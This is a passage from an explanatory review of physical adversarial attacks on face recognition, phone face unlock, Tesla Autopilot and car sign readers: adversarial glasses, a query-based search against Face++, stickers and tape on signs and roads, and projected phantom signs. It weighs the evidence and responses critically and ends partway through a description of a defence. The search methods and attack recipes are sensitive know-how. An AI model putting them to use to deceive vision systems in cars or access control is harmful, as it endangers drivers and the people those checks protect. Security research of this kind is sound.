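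In the first experiment, people wore real glasses in front of a camera, and the targets were research models. The team adapted another group's published face network, trained on 2,622 celebrities, into two versions. One recognised ten people and the other 143, and both included the three team members who wore the glasses. In this white-box attack, a program searched for colours that worked across a set of photographs of the wearer, favoured smooth patterns that a camera could capture, and used the same non-printability score as RP2. It could change only the frames, which covered about 6% of the picture. Printing a pair cost about $0.22.

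Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the wearer and the model. Impersonation was far less even:

| Research model | Wearer | Person to be impersonated | Labelled as that person | Also above the confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | First author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | First author | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
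| 143 people | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for access control, where an operator normally accepts a match only above some level of confidence. Sharif and colleagues chose thresholds that still admitted about 92% of genuine users. At those thresholds, two of the six impersonations failed completely, and a third succeeded in fewer than half the photographs. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, with neutral expressions. The team warned that an attacker trying to fool a street camera may not control the light or the distance.

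The second experiment used a commercial service, Face++, which let customers upload labelled photographs and trained a recogniser on them. The team gave it photographs of the same ten people used for the smaller research model. To test the attack, they drew the glasses frames onto digital photographs and uploaded them; they "did not attempt to physically realize the attack". The model was again built from the attackers' own pictures, but this time that was how the service was meant to be used, since a customer who wants to recognise staff at a door has to supply photographs of the staff.

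Face++ returned the three most likely people for each picture, with a score for each. The program started with 25 pairs of randomly coloured glasses and gave every pair a penalty:

penalty = rank of the wanted person × (top score ÷ wanted person's score)

If the wanted person came third with a score of 20 and the leader had 60, the penalty was 3 × 60/20 = 9. It fell to 1 when the wanted person came first. The program then moved the colours of all 25 pairs towards the designs with the lowest penalties and tested them again. When the wanted person was not among the three names, the program could not calculate a penalty, so it aimed at someone who was, because the changed designs might bring up the wanted name.

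All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, with averages of 25 to 134 queries. Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, far more than the attacks needed. The lowest average equals the size of the opening batch, which suggests that random colours were enough for that pair of people. Impersonation may be unusually easy against a model that recognises only ten people. On the network with 2,622 celebrities, which the team attacked digitally, impersonation succeeded in 91.67% of attempts instead of 100%, and the team suspected that the faces lying between the attacker's and the target's made it harder.

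Printed glasses might not have worked as well on Face++ as the drawn ones did. On the two smaller research models, drawn glasses achieved impersonation every time, while worn glasses succeeded in from 16% to 100% of photographs. If Face++ reacted similarly, only some of the attacks would have worked with printed glasses.

Press coverage claimed much more than either experiment showed. Boing Boing (2016) wrote that the glasses could fool industrial-strength systems, including Alibaba's "smile to pay", and quoted the success rate of "up to 100%", but the paper reports no test on Alibaba's system. The same group's follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), describes more robust and less conspicuous frames.

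Sharif and colleagues also attacked face detection, the step before recognition, in which software finds the faces in a picture. They chose the Viola-Jones detector, which was the most popular at the time and could be inspected because its code is public. By altering pixels on the face they hid 19 of 20 faces from it, and by adding accessories such as a wig and a winter hat they hid all 20. These attacks existed only as image files. The more recent *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) develops physical patches against face detectors whose internals the attacker does not know.

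### The phones that RealAI said it had opened

In January 2021, *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reported that RealAI, a Chinese firm with roots in Tsinghua University's artificial intelligence institute, had tried to unlock 20 phones with a printed pattern on a pair of glasses. An algorithm had computed the pattern for the eye region from a photograph of the phone's owner. The glasses unlocked all 19 Android phones within 15 minutes, but not the remaining phone, an iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. RealAI also said that it had passed the face checks of government and financial apps and had opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

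If this is accurate, it is the broadest physical attack on deployed face recognition among the cases described here, and it worked on phones that millions of people carried. But the claim rests on RealAI's own account, which Kang relays without citing an independent test or a reply from a phone maker. He does not name the Android models or say how many attempts each one took.

The account also omits a simple control, which is to test whether an ordinary printed photograph of the owner would have opened the same phones. It may well have done. *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that a flat printed photograph opened 133 (64%) of the 208 phones it has tested since October 2022. The share was 53% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, with a slight improvement in 2025. The affected brands include Honor, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung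 and Motorola, but not Apple. The phones Which? tested are newer than the ones RealAI used, but there is no reason to think that older ones were stricter. The security firm IOActive (2022) got past face unlock on all five phones it examined, including a Samsung Galaxy S10+ and a Xiaomi Mi 9, for at least one participant per phone.

An eye patch made from a photograph of the owner might therefore have worked partly because it looked like the owner's eyes. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition* supports this suspicion with its finding that patches made of face-like features carry over better to unknown models than patches made of arbitrary noise. The more a patch resembles part of a real face, the harder it is to tell whether it exploited an error in the model or supplied the facial features the model is meant to match.

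### Copying a face and exploiting an error

The distinction between presenting a copy of someone's face and wearing adversarial glasses matters because they attack different parts of a face check. Chen, Ma and Ma (2019), in *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, divide the check into capturing the face, preparing the image, testing whether a live person is present (liveness detection) and comparing the face with the stored one. A mask, a printed photograph or a replayed video shows the system the right face, so the comparison step correctly finds a match. The attack succeeds if liveness detection fails to notice that the face is a copy. Feeding a manipulated video into an online identity check exploits the same weakness. Someone wearing adversarial glasses is a live person whose face differs from the stored one, so the attack succeeds only if the comparison step makes a mistake.

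By this test, the best-known attacks on Apple's Face ID were not adversarial examples. The Next Web (2019) reports that a Vietnamese security firm released footage in 2017 of a $150 mask unlocking an iPhone X, but the mask copied a face. It also reports that in 2019 researchers unlocked a victim's phone by putting glasses on the victim, having found that Face ID does not extract depth information from the eye area when it recognises glasses. The phone was scanning the right face, so the glasses exploited a rule in the check rather than making the system mistake one person for another. Face ID's use of depth may also explain why RealAI's flat print failed on the iPhone, although a result from one phone is weak evidence.

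Makers can add depth sensors or better liveness detection to stop photographs and masks. These defences also seem to help considerably against adversarial patterns. The wearer moves and blinks like anyone else and most of the face really is three-dimensional, but a printed patch is still a piece of paper. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) observes that attacks which work on a recognition model alone become less practical in a complete system, because the anti-spoofing model (the part that detects fakes) catches a substantial number of them. The attack in that paper is therefore designed to fool both models together.

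Wang, Liu and colleagues note in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* that earlier physical attacks on face recognition often depend on patterns that look suspicious to bystanders and are sensitive to the surroundings. Looking suspicious is a handicap at a staffed entrance, but it hardly matters to someone alone with a stolen phone. On most of the phone models that Which? tested, that person would not have needed an adversarial pattern.

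## Demonstrations on single production cars

A production car is harder to test than an online image service. Someone has to put the altered object in front of it, often while driving, and the car usually shows only its final decision, not the scores an attacker would use to improve a pattern. The teams that attacked cars from 2019 onwards worked around these limits in different ways. One broke into the car's computer to read the scores, and another prepared signs on research models and filtered them before printing. A third started with computed stickers and found that a strip of tape was enough to fool the car.

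### Tesla's wipers and a false lane

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, had already broken into Teslas remotely. For this work, its researchers had root privilege (full administrative control) on the Autopilot computer, so they could read its programs, watch them run and replace data passing between them.

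Root access let the researchers intercept each camera picture just before it reached the neural network, replace it with their own and read the network's score. They could not compute a gradient because parts of the network existed only as compiled code, so they had to search for an attack by trial and error.

The team began with the automatic wipers. Traditional systems detect rain with an optical sensor, but Tesla uses a fisheye camera and a small network that outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The team counted an image as successful if its score reached a threshold such as 0.25.

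Each trial took at least a second. At that speed, Ilyas and colleagues' attack on a research model would typically take almost 14 hours. The team therefore chose particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs no gradient and, in their tests, got results faster than the alternatives. The program creates 50 random noise patterns, adds each one to a photograph and has the car score the results. It then shifts each pattern towards a mix of its own best version so far and the best version found by any of the 50, and has the car score them again. One search raised a picture's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with changes that people could hardly see. When the researchers uploaded the picture to the car, the wipers started running very fast.

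Up to this point, the team had tested the attack only as an image file inside a computer they controlled. An attacker cannot cover a fisheye camera's whole view with printed noise, so the researchers put a television in front of the car and searched for a pattern to show on it, using the car's own score to evaluate each attempt. Scattered black and white dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-graphics texture that can resemble stone or water, worked as well as sprinkling water on the windscreen. Electrek reported that the team had shown the camera images of water, but the pattern was a generated texture, which makes the result more surprising. The researchers suggested that an attacker could use a roadside display or the advertising screen in a taxi's rear window, but they reported tests only with the television and gave no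 success rate for them.

In the lane experiments, the team first tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. Patches stuck around the line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would probably notice even the smallest version that worked. The researchers concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

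The network's ability to recognise a lane from a few worn fragments suggested the opposite attack, since it might also detect a lane from fragments that somebody had added. In image files, three tiny squares on the road surface were enough for the network to detect a lane with high confidence. The team then stuck a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. In the middle of the junction, it treated the line that should have been on its left as its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane.

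The white paper gives neither the car's speed nor the number of runs. It attributes the error to the car steering by lane recognition alone, with no later check on the network's output. A system that detected that the false line led into the oncoming lane could have ignored it, even if the stickers fooled the lane recognition.

Tencent Keen Security Lab stresses that neither the wiper attack nor the lane attack requires root access to the victim's car. This is true of the final step, such as putting stickers on a road, but the researchers developed the patterns using a car with root access and would otherwise have had to guess. An attacker would first need to break into one car of the right kind. The stickers might then work on other cars with the same software, though the team tested only one car.

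Their third demonstration did depend on root access throughout. They steered the Model S with a wireless gamepad by sending false steering commands through the compromised Autopilot computer. This worked even at high speed when adaptive cruise control was on. It is the most alarming of the three, but it was an ordinary computer break-in, and no camera misread anything. Tesla could stop it by repairing the software, whereas a network that accepts stickers as a lane has no single faulty line of code to repair. Release 2018.24 closed the hole the team had used to gain root.

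Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply to each demonstration. Tesla said of the wiper demonstration that a television directly in front of the windscreen is "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It added that the automatic wiper setting was still a beta feature and that drivers could switch to manual. In response to the lane demonstration, it said that the researchers had altered the surroundings, and that a driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should be ready to do so. For the gamepad demonstration, it said that it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and issued another security update in 2018, both before the lab reported this research.

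According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also told the lab that the report did not qualify for a bug bounty, a payment for reporting security flaws, but acknowledged the "extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill" behind the work. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised the lab.

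Tesla's answer on the wipers is reasonable, since wipers on a dry windscreen are a nuisance and drivers rarely park in front of a television. Its answer on the lane is weaker, because every physical attack alters the surroundings and a few stickers are much easier to place than a screen. Drivers are required to be ready to take over, but they might not react in time when the car drifts towards oncoming traffic in the middle of a junction, and neither Tesla nor the lab published a test of that.

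### Printed speed limits on a test track

Four months later, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested whether signs prepared entirely on other models would fool a production sign reader, an approach that required no break-in. They worked in the automotive security unit of Harman International, a car electronics supplier, and chose speed-limit signs because most commercial sign readers of the time recognised nothing else.

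They trained two classifiers as surrogates on German signs for eight speed limits. Both classified at least 98% of their test pictures correctly. They then searched for a pattern using expectation over transformation, with two changes. First, the program drew new random simulated views at every step so that the pattern would not be tuned to one particular set, whereas earlier work on printed signs had fixed the set at the start. Second, the program penalised any colour other than grey, because a red or green blotch stands out on a mostly black and white speed limit sign, while a grey smudge can pass for wear or sun damage.

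The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool the car. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few good ones would have been slow and expensive, so they held a preliminary round indoors. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away and at up to 45 degrees to either side, and gave the photographs to a third classifier that had played no part in the design. Each sign received a score:

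score = views with the clean sign read correctly and the altered sign misread ÷ views with the clean sign read correctly

Suppose the third classifier correctly classifies the clean sign from 25 of 28 positions and misclassifies the altered version from 24 of those 25. The score is 24/25, or 0.96. The other three positions do not count, because the classifier failed there without any attack. About 100 signs scored above 0.9, and the team chose by hand which of these to print.

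The researchers placed the printed signs among unaltered ones around a test track in the Negev desert near Beersheba and drove a car past them for several laps. The speed ranged from 30 to 70 km/h, and the car's position in the lane and the daylight also varied. They recorded the sign reader's output from the CAN bus, the internal network over which a car's computers exchange messages. The results therefore show what the sign reader sent to the rest of the car, but the paper does not describe what the driver saw on the display.

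The car reacted to altered signs in four ways. Sometimes it reported the true limit, which the team counted as a failed attack, and sometimes it reported the limit the team had chosen, which they counted as a success. Sometimes it reported nothing, which they also counted as a failure because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid defence. Sometimes the whole sign reader froze for about a minute. The team had not expected this and could not explain it, but they counted it as a success because the driver loses the function.

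Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The figure is a share of signs, not of passes, and it describes an attacker who filters candidates before printing. The researchers had discarded more than nine in ten of theirs, as a real attacker would have every reason to do. The scoring also makes the figure hard to compare with others. Freezes raise it even though the car did not misread the sign, and silent passes lower it even though they would count as successes in a hiding attack.

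The repetition is better evidence than the percentage, because if a car misreads an altered sign lap after lap, at different speeds and in changing light, chance is unlikely to be the cause. An error rate for the unaltered signs on the same track would strengthen the case, but the paper does not give one.

Morgulis and colleagues presented their experiment as the first in which an adversarial object fooled a commercial classification system in a real-world scenario. This may well be true of sign readers, but it is doubtful as a general claim, because Tesla's rain detector is also a commercial classifier and they mention the television test themselves. They were more sceptical about the false lane, which they described as not yet demonstrated in real driving conditions.

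The paper does not name the car or its maker, give the exact number of printed signs or laps, or include a reply from a manufacturer. Because the car is unnamed, owners cannot find out whether theirs is affected, and other teams cannot check the result on the same model.

### From four stickers to one strip of tape

The best-known demonstration on a real car came from the security firm McAfee. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of McAfee's work, which began with reproducing published attacks, including the 2017 stop-sign stickers. Its researchers made stickers that caused their own webcam-fed classifier to classify a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. They then moved on to speed-limit signs because, in McAfee's view, cars did not yet use stop signs to control the brakes. Those attacks also succeeded, and in one published example the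 webcam classifier classified an altered 35 mph sign as 45 mph.

The researchers then tested the stickers on two cars belonging to colleagues, a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance technology. Almost immediately, the car read the speed limit as 85 mph.

The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. Fooling the webcam classifier had taken four stickers in specific places, and stickers in random positions had little effect on it. The Tesla kept misreading the sign with fewer stickers. A single piece of black electrical tape about two inches (5 cm) long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car display 85 instead of 35.

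The team then looked for a function of the car that used the number. They found it in owners' forums and in Tesla's release notes. Tesla's Speed Assist determined the speed limit, and a software update had allowed drivers to set the cruise control to that value at once. The chain then had four steps:

1. The camera reads the altered sign as 85 mph.
2. Speed Assist adopts 85 mph as the current limit.
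3. The driver double-taps the lever that switches on the cruise control.
4. The cruise control takes 85 mph as its set speed and the car accelerates towards it.

A researcher who owned a suitable Tesla tried this, and the car began to speed up by itself. The testers braked well before it reached 85 mph.

The third step limits the danger, because the car accelerates only if the driver switches on the cruise control in a particular way while the false limit is in force. McAfee added that the effect seemed possible only on "the first implementation of TACC", its abbreviation for Tesla's cruise control. The phrase could mean the first version of the function or the first time a driver switches it on, and the two readings imply very different numbers of affected journeys. In either case the driver can see 85 on the display and feel the car accelerate.

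The 50 in MIT Technology Review's headline *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* is the difference between 35 and 85, but the testers braked before the car had gained that much speed. The same article describes the earlier sticker experiment as a Tesla "veering into the wrong lane in traffic", although the white paper mentions no traffic.

McAfee told Tesla about the flaw on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, then published on 19 February 2020. Both companies had more than four months' notice, longer than the 90 days McAfee's disclosure policy requires. By McAfee's account, both were interested and grateful, but neither said it planned to fix the existing platform. Mobileye indicated that newer versions of its camera system dealt with the problem. McAfee's researchers tested one 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, though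 they described their testing as very limited. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not appear to read signs at all.

The post also mentions that more than 40 million vehicles use Mobileye cameras. That figure covers Mobileye's systems in general, and the 2016 Teslas are a small part of it. Other cars with the same chip may not pass a detected speed limit to their cruise control, so the figure doesn't show how many cars could be made to speed up by tape on a sign.

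McAfee could imagine someone using the attack to cause harm, but called the work "highly academic at this time". In Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*, Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, looked 10 to 20 years ahead to vehicles that drive without human oversight and said such issues would become very real at some point.

### Whether a longer 3 is an adversarial attack

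Mobileye reportedly objected that tape which could mislead a human driver is not an adversarial attack. McAfee's post does not mention this objection. The objection deserves an answer, because if a driver would also read the badly defaced sign as an 85, the camera's mistake is understandable.

McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. This fits both McAfee's account and Mobileye's, because someone who noticed nothing unusual may have read 35 and overlooked the tape, or may have read 85 and seen no reason to doubt it. It would have been more useful to ask people which number they saw, preferably after a brief look from the distance at which a driver reads a sign, but McAfee reports no such test.

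The shape of the digits favours McAfee, at least at close range. An 8 has two closed loops, and a 3 with a longer middle bar is still open on the left, above and below the bar. A person standing in front of the sign would probably see a 3 with a mark on it. From far away or in poor light the gaps may blur, which makes Mobileye's argument more plausible. But a driver who thinks they see an 85 on a street where people drive at 35 will usually look again, and a car could similarly check the reading against a map or the previous limit.

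Mobileye has a better point about the source of the error. The original stickers came from a search on McAfee's own classifier, but the researchers then removed most of that design by hand, and the strip of tape was what remained. The altered sign in the webcam example was also read as 45, whereas the Tesla displayed 85. This suggests that the car was not repeating the error the stickers were designed to cause, and may simply have been bad at telling a marked 3 from an 8. The test is therefore good evidence that a crude alteration could fool a product on sale, but it does little to show that the mathematical methods behind adversarial examples transfer to such a product.

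The same doubt applies to parts of the earlier work on the Model S. The pattern on the television looked somewhat like water, and the stickers on the road somewhat like a worn lane line, so both networks were responding to features they had been trained to detect. People would still not have been fooled, because they can see that the water is on a screen and that the line leads into oncoming traffic. Morgulis and colleagues' signs are the clearest case of a computed attack on a car's sign reader. The researchers found the grey patterns by running a search on unrelated classifiers, and the car reported the speed limit they had chosen.

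Whether a failure is called an adversarial attack makes no difference to someone sitting in the car, but it matters more to the engineers because the fixes differ. Training a camera on computed patterns may help if those are what it fails on, while a camera that misreads a speed limit sign because of a strip of tape needs better digit reading and a check for implausible limits. That check would also catch many computed attacks.

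### Two later tests on one car each

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia and colleagues, whose simulation of blur and distance is described above, tested their printed signs on a new 2021 car of an unnamed model. The car's sign reader recognised only speed limits, so they altered a 40 km/h sign, which they considered especially dangerous to miss because it often stands at motorway exits.

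They had developed four attacks on YOLO v5 but reported only two on the car, one to hide the sign and one to have it misread as any other sign. Their results on research models may explain why they reported only those two. The first column below gives success rates from a drive at 20 to 30 km/h, in which the researchers filmed the signs and ran their own YOLO v5 on the video. The next three columns show how well the same signs worked against other research detectors.

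| Attack | YOLO v5, filmed from a moving car | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | CenterNet | 2021 production car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the 40 km/h sign | 96.48% | 95.02% | 71.02% | 97.64% | Did not display 40 |
| Have it read as any other sign | 90.48% | 99.78% | 52.18% | 47.8% | Did not display 40 |
| Have it read as 60 km/h | 92.87% | 58.62% | 2.03% | 0% | – |
| Make a meaningless pattern read as 5 km/h | 60.48% | 54.73% | 11.94% | 19.65% | – |

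Attacks that destroy a sign's features transfer fairly well to unfamiliar models, but attacks that imitate a particular other sign often do not. The researchers explain that an attacker who wants a specific label has to add that label's features as well as remove the original ones, and more can go wrong between the printer and the camera. Liu and colleagues had found a similar difference on Clarifai's image service.

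The percentages in the table describe single frames on research models, whereas the car test recorded only whether the car displayed the correct limit. The car normally displayed the limit of 40 after passing the sign, but did not after passing any altered version. The driver would therefore not have received the right limit, but the test cannot distinguish between the two attacks because the researchers counted the absence of the correct number as success in both.

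Jia's team called the result potentially life-threatening, but observed only a missing number on a screen in a car with a driver. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the 2022 attack on four other cars. They also confirmed with Jia's team that it had tried each attack on the car only once.

The same survey by Wang and colleagues lists one more test on a single car. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied pictures from text-to-image generators and tried an appearing attack on one Tesla model. Here, too, the researchers tried each attack once. Three of the five also worked on Wang and colleagues' later study, so its criticism is partly of their own work.

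### What one car and one site can show

The laps in the Negev and the strip of tape on the 35 mph sign showed that the tracking, filtering and engineering in a finished product do not defeat every altered sign. Before 2019 a sceptic could still argue that they would. One car is enough to disprove that general claim, however common the car is and however carefully the researchers chose their best sign.

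It is much harder to establish how often an attack would work, and a single pass provides very little evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Three successes out of three would rule out rates below about 37%, since an attack with that rate would succeed three times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Ten out of ten would rule out rates below about 74%. These figures assume that the passes are independent. Ten passes on one afternoon share the same printed sign, the same camera and similar light, and they may all succeed for a reason that disappears the next morning. Morgulis and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by varying speed, lane position and light over several hours.

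Results from one model are also weak evidence about the rest of the market. Wang and colleagues estimate that the single-model tests by Jia's team and by Sato's team could represent at most 3.8% of the commercial sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, or an unknown share where the researchers had not named the car. Even within one brand, a result can soon stop applying to newer cars. The 2016 Teslas misread the tape, but the newer Teslas of 2020 seemed not to read signs at all.

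Testing on a closed track can overstate the danger of an attack. The track has no mapped speed limits, so a car that normally compares signs with stored limits cannot do so there. An older Tesla manual describes this comparison for Speed Assist, and McAfee does not discuss in its post whether the car had a stored limit for the road used in the tape test. If it had none, the same tape might have failed on a mapped street. Tests can also understate the danger, because a test driver watches for the error and brakes at once, while an ordinary driver who trusts the display may take longer.

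## Signs and objects projected with light

An attacker who uses light can switch it off afterwards, whereas tape and stickers stay on a sign, where anyone who looks closely can find them. In 2019, a group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel began testing whether driver assistance products would treat road signs shown by a projector or screen as real. The group later ran similar tests with images of people and lane markings.

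Their first target was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an accessory with a camera behind the windscreen and a small display for speed limits and warnings. It informs the driver but does not steer, brake or accelerate.

### A speed limit from a drone

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) describe driving a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye device at about 25 km/h while a portable projector showed speed limit signs on a white screen. Each projection was an appearing attack, meaning that it showed a sign where the road had none. The researchers could not inspect Mobileye's software, so they changed one property of the sign at a time and watched the device's display.

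The device accepted signs in every colour scheme tested, including plain black and white, but ignored all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle, a hexagon and a star. It missed signs less than 16 cm across but accepted a wide range of larger ones, at distances of roughly 5 to 16 metres.

The team also projected 21 numbers that they thought did not appear on real speed limit signs. The device displayed 69, 71 and 88 as 60, 70 and 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It displayed 5 unchanged and ignored the other 15. Nassi and his co-authors concluded that the device does not ignore incorrect signs, although it ignored most of the ones they projected.

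The device detected a projected sign displayed for only 100 milliseconds, during which the car moved about 70 cm. Shorter flashes failed, probably because the camera does not take pictures often enough to catch them. At 30 frames a second, a common rate, the camera would capture only three frames in 100 milliseconds, so any tracking in the device would have to accept a sign after very few frames. The effect can also outlast the flash in cars that keep a detected sign in memory.

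The team made 20 drives in each hour of the day to measure the effect of daylight. The attack worked at every hour, but best in the evening and at night, when the projection stood out more. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes the brightest condition as roughly noon on a cloudy day, so the results provide little evidence about direct sun, where a stronger projector might help.

For the final demonstration, the team mounted the projector on a drone. It projected the sign onto a building near the passing car, according to Nassi, Nassi and colleagues in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*. The Mobileye's display showed a limit of 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 30. The researchers filmed this but gave no success rate for the drone. The Mobileye could not have made the Renault speed up, so any danger depended on the driver believing the display.

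Mobileye's senior executives discussed the test with an Ars Technica reporter in a conference call. They rejected the word "spoofing", which they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. In the reporter's summary, they saw no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, because the system had seen a picture of a street sign and that was good enough. *Phantom Menace*, a short news item about the group's later work, quotes Mobileye directly in almost the same words.

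The executives also argued that this level of image recognition would be sufficient in a semi-autonomous car, which could use conflicting inputs such as GPS to limit the damage. But under the European rule, a real numerical sign overrides the map, so the car first has to distinguish real signs from fake ones.

### A phantom pedestrian and a hacked advertisement

The group then tested a car that acts on what it detects, a Tesla Model X, in two hardware generations (HW 2.5 and HW 3), and tested the Mobileye device again. *Phantom of the ADAS*, presented in 2020 by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, uses "phantom" to mean a picture without depth that a driver assistance system takes for a real object.

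In the earlier tests, on a Tesla with HW 2.5, the researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove towards it with the cruise control set at 18 mph. The car displayed a pedestrian and slowed to 14 mph. It also swerved to follow projected lane markings. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, which the university's security group, Cyber@BGU, reprinted from Ars Technica, adds that an assistant held the projector because local law restricted drones. Projectors costing $200 to $300 were sufficient, including a 100-lumen model.

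Ars Technica's writer thought the Tesla had responded fairly reasonably. That is a fair view of the pedestrian test, since slowing by 4 mph is a minor precaution when something looks like a person. The view is harder to defend for the false-lane test, where the car steered in an unsafe direction and the driver had to brake and take over.

The group also measured how long a phantom stop sign had to be visible. They prepared 24 videos for a projector that shows 24 frames a second, with the sign lasting one frame in the first video, two in the second and so on up to a full second. Each video showed the sign at the different possible times within a second, so that the result would not depend on when it appeared. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than ten frames, or about 0.42 seconds.

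Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint from Wired, gives the same figure for the Tesla and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye device. But in the opening summary of its project page, the group says that a 125-millisecond sign stopped the Tesla. That is an eighth of a second, Wired's figure for the Mobileye, so the group may have mixed up the two products. The 0.42 seconds is also a threshold for reliable detection, so a shorter flash may still work sometimes.

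In the best-known demonstration, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Demo* that they hid a stop sign in a McDonald's advertisement, using a program to look for parts of the video where viewers would be least likely to notice it. The sign appeared in the upper left corner of the picture for half a second. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television, placed in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a hacked digital billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. The same technique made the Mobileye device issue false notifications.

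A real billboard is much larger than a television and usually stands beside or above the road. The researchers told Wired that they could easily adapt the attack to a highway billboard, but they did not test one. The demonstration therefore shows that a production car stopped for a sign inside an advertisement, but not how often cars would do so on an ordinary road.

Phantoms leave no mark on the road surface or the sign, which makes the attack harder to trace than one that uses stickers. The group stresses that they leave no evidence at the scene, but a dashcam, or a car that stores its own video, could still have recorded the flash.

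### A correct reading of a false sign

People and networks both recognise a projected stop sign as a stop sign, so a phantom of this kind is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense. The altered images of 2013 looked unchanged to people, but a network classified them differently. To project a phantom, the attacker needs no gradient, surrogate model or special pattern. The system identifies the picture correctly but fails to distinguish it from a real sign that applies to the road.

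The sign readers in these tests seem to have had no effective equivalent of the liveness detection meant to stop a printed photograph from unlocking a phone. The detectors learned from examples of real objects, and nobody trained them to tell these from projections. Nassi and colleagues therefore argue on their project page that phantoms are not bugs a programmer could fix with an extra line of code.

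Mobileye's definition of spoofing fits poorly with its reported objection to McAfee's tape test. It objected to the tape test because the altered sign could also mislead a human driver, but to the projections because a human would recognise the attack. Under both objections, an attack would count only if people neither noticed it nor were misled by it.

Other sensors could in principle expose a phantom. The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a body where the pedestrian was projected. Nassi and colleagues infer that the car used the camera's detection despite the conflicting sensor data, and they suspect a deliberate "better safe than sorry" policy. Tesla has not confirmed this in any reply published by the group or the press.

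Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that the attacks would not work on most truly autonomous cars. Those cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser light and is unaffected by the picture on a billboard. His argument is strong for a phantom pedestrian, because lidar would show an empty road, but weaker for a phantom sign. A real stop sign is also flat, and lidar can confirm that a billboard exists without determining whether the sign on it applies to traffic. The Ben-Gurion group tested no car with lidar, so neither side had direct evidence.

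Nassi told Wired that a car that requires confirmation from a second sensor will probably have some accidents with real obstacles, because it will ignore everything its other sensors miss.

In one of its two replies, Tesla declined to comment on the earlier tests because the researchers had manually changed the car's internal configuration to enable an experimental stop-sign feature, according to *Phantom Menace*. This is a reasonable objection to the early stop-sign results, since an ordinary owner's car might not have reacted. It applies less to the phantom pedestrian and the false lane, which involved different functions.

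The group had kept both companies informed by email since May 2020. In October, Tesla replied that Autopilot is only for a "fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not keep their full attention on the road while using it. Ars Technica cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. An attentive driver can also do less about a sudden stop than about a wrong speed limit, because the car has already braked by the time the driver understands why. Neither company answered Wired's request for comment.

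### Four checks on whether a sign is real

In *MobilBye*, the group had suggested printing a code on each sign that carried a digital signature with the sign's type and location, so that a car could verify both. This would require new signs along every road, and they noted that an attacker who could falsify the car's GPS position might still deceive it.

*Phantom of the ADAS* proposes a check that needs only the car's camera. When a detector finds a sign, the system, called GhostBusters, passes it to four small neural networks, each of which receives different information:

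- The light network sees only how bright each part of the sign is, because a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- The surface network sees the sign in full colour and looks for bricks, leaves or other textures showing through.
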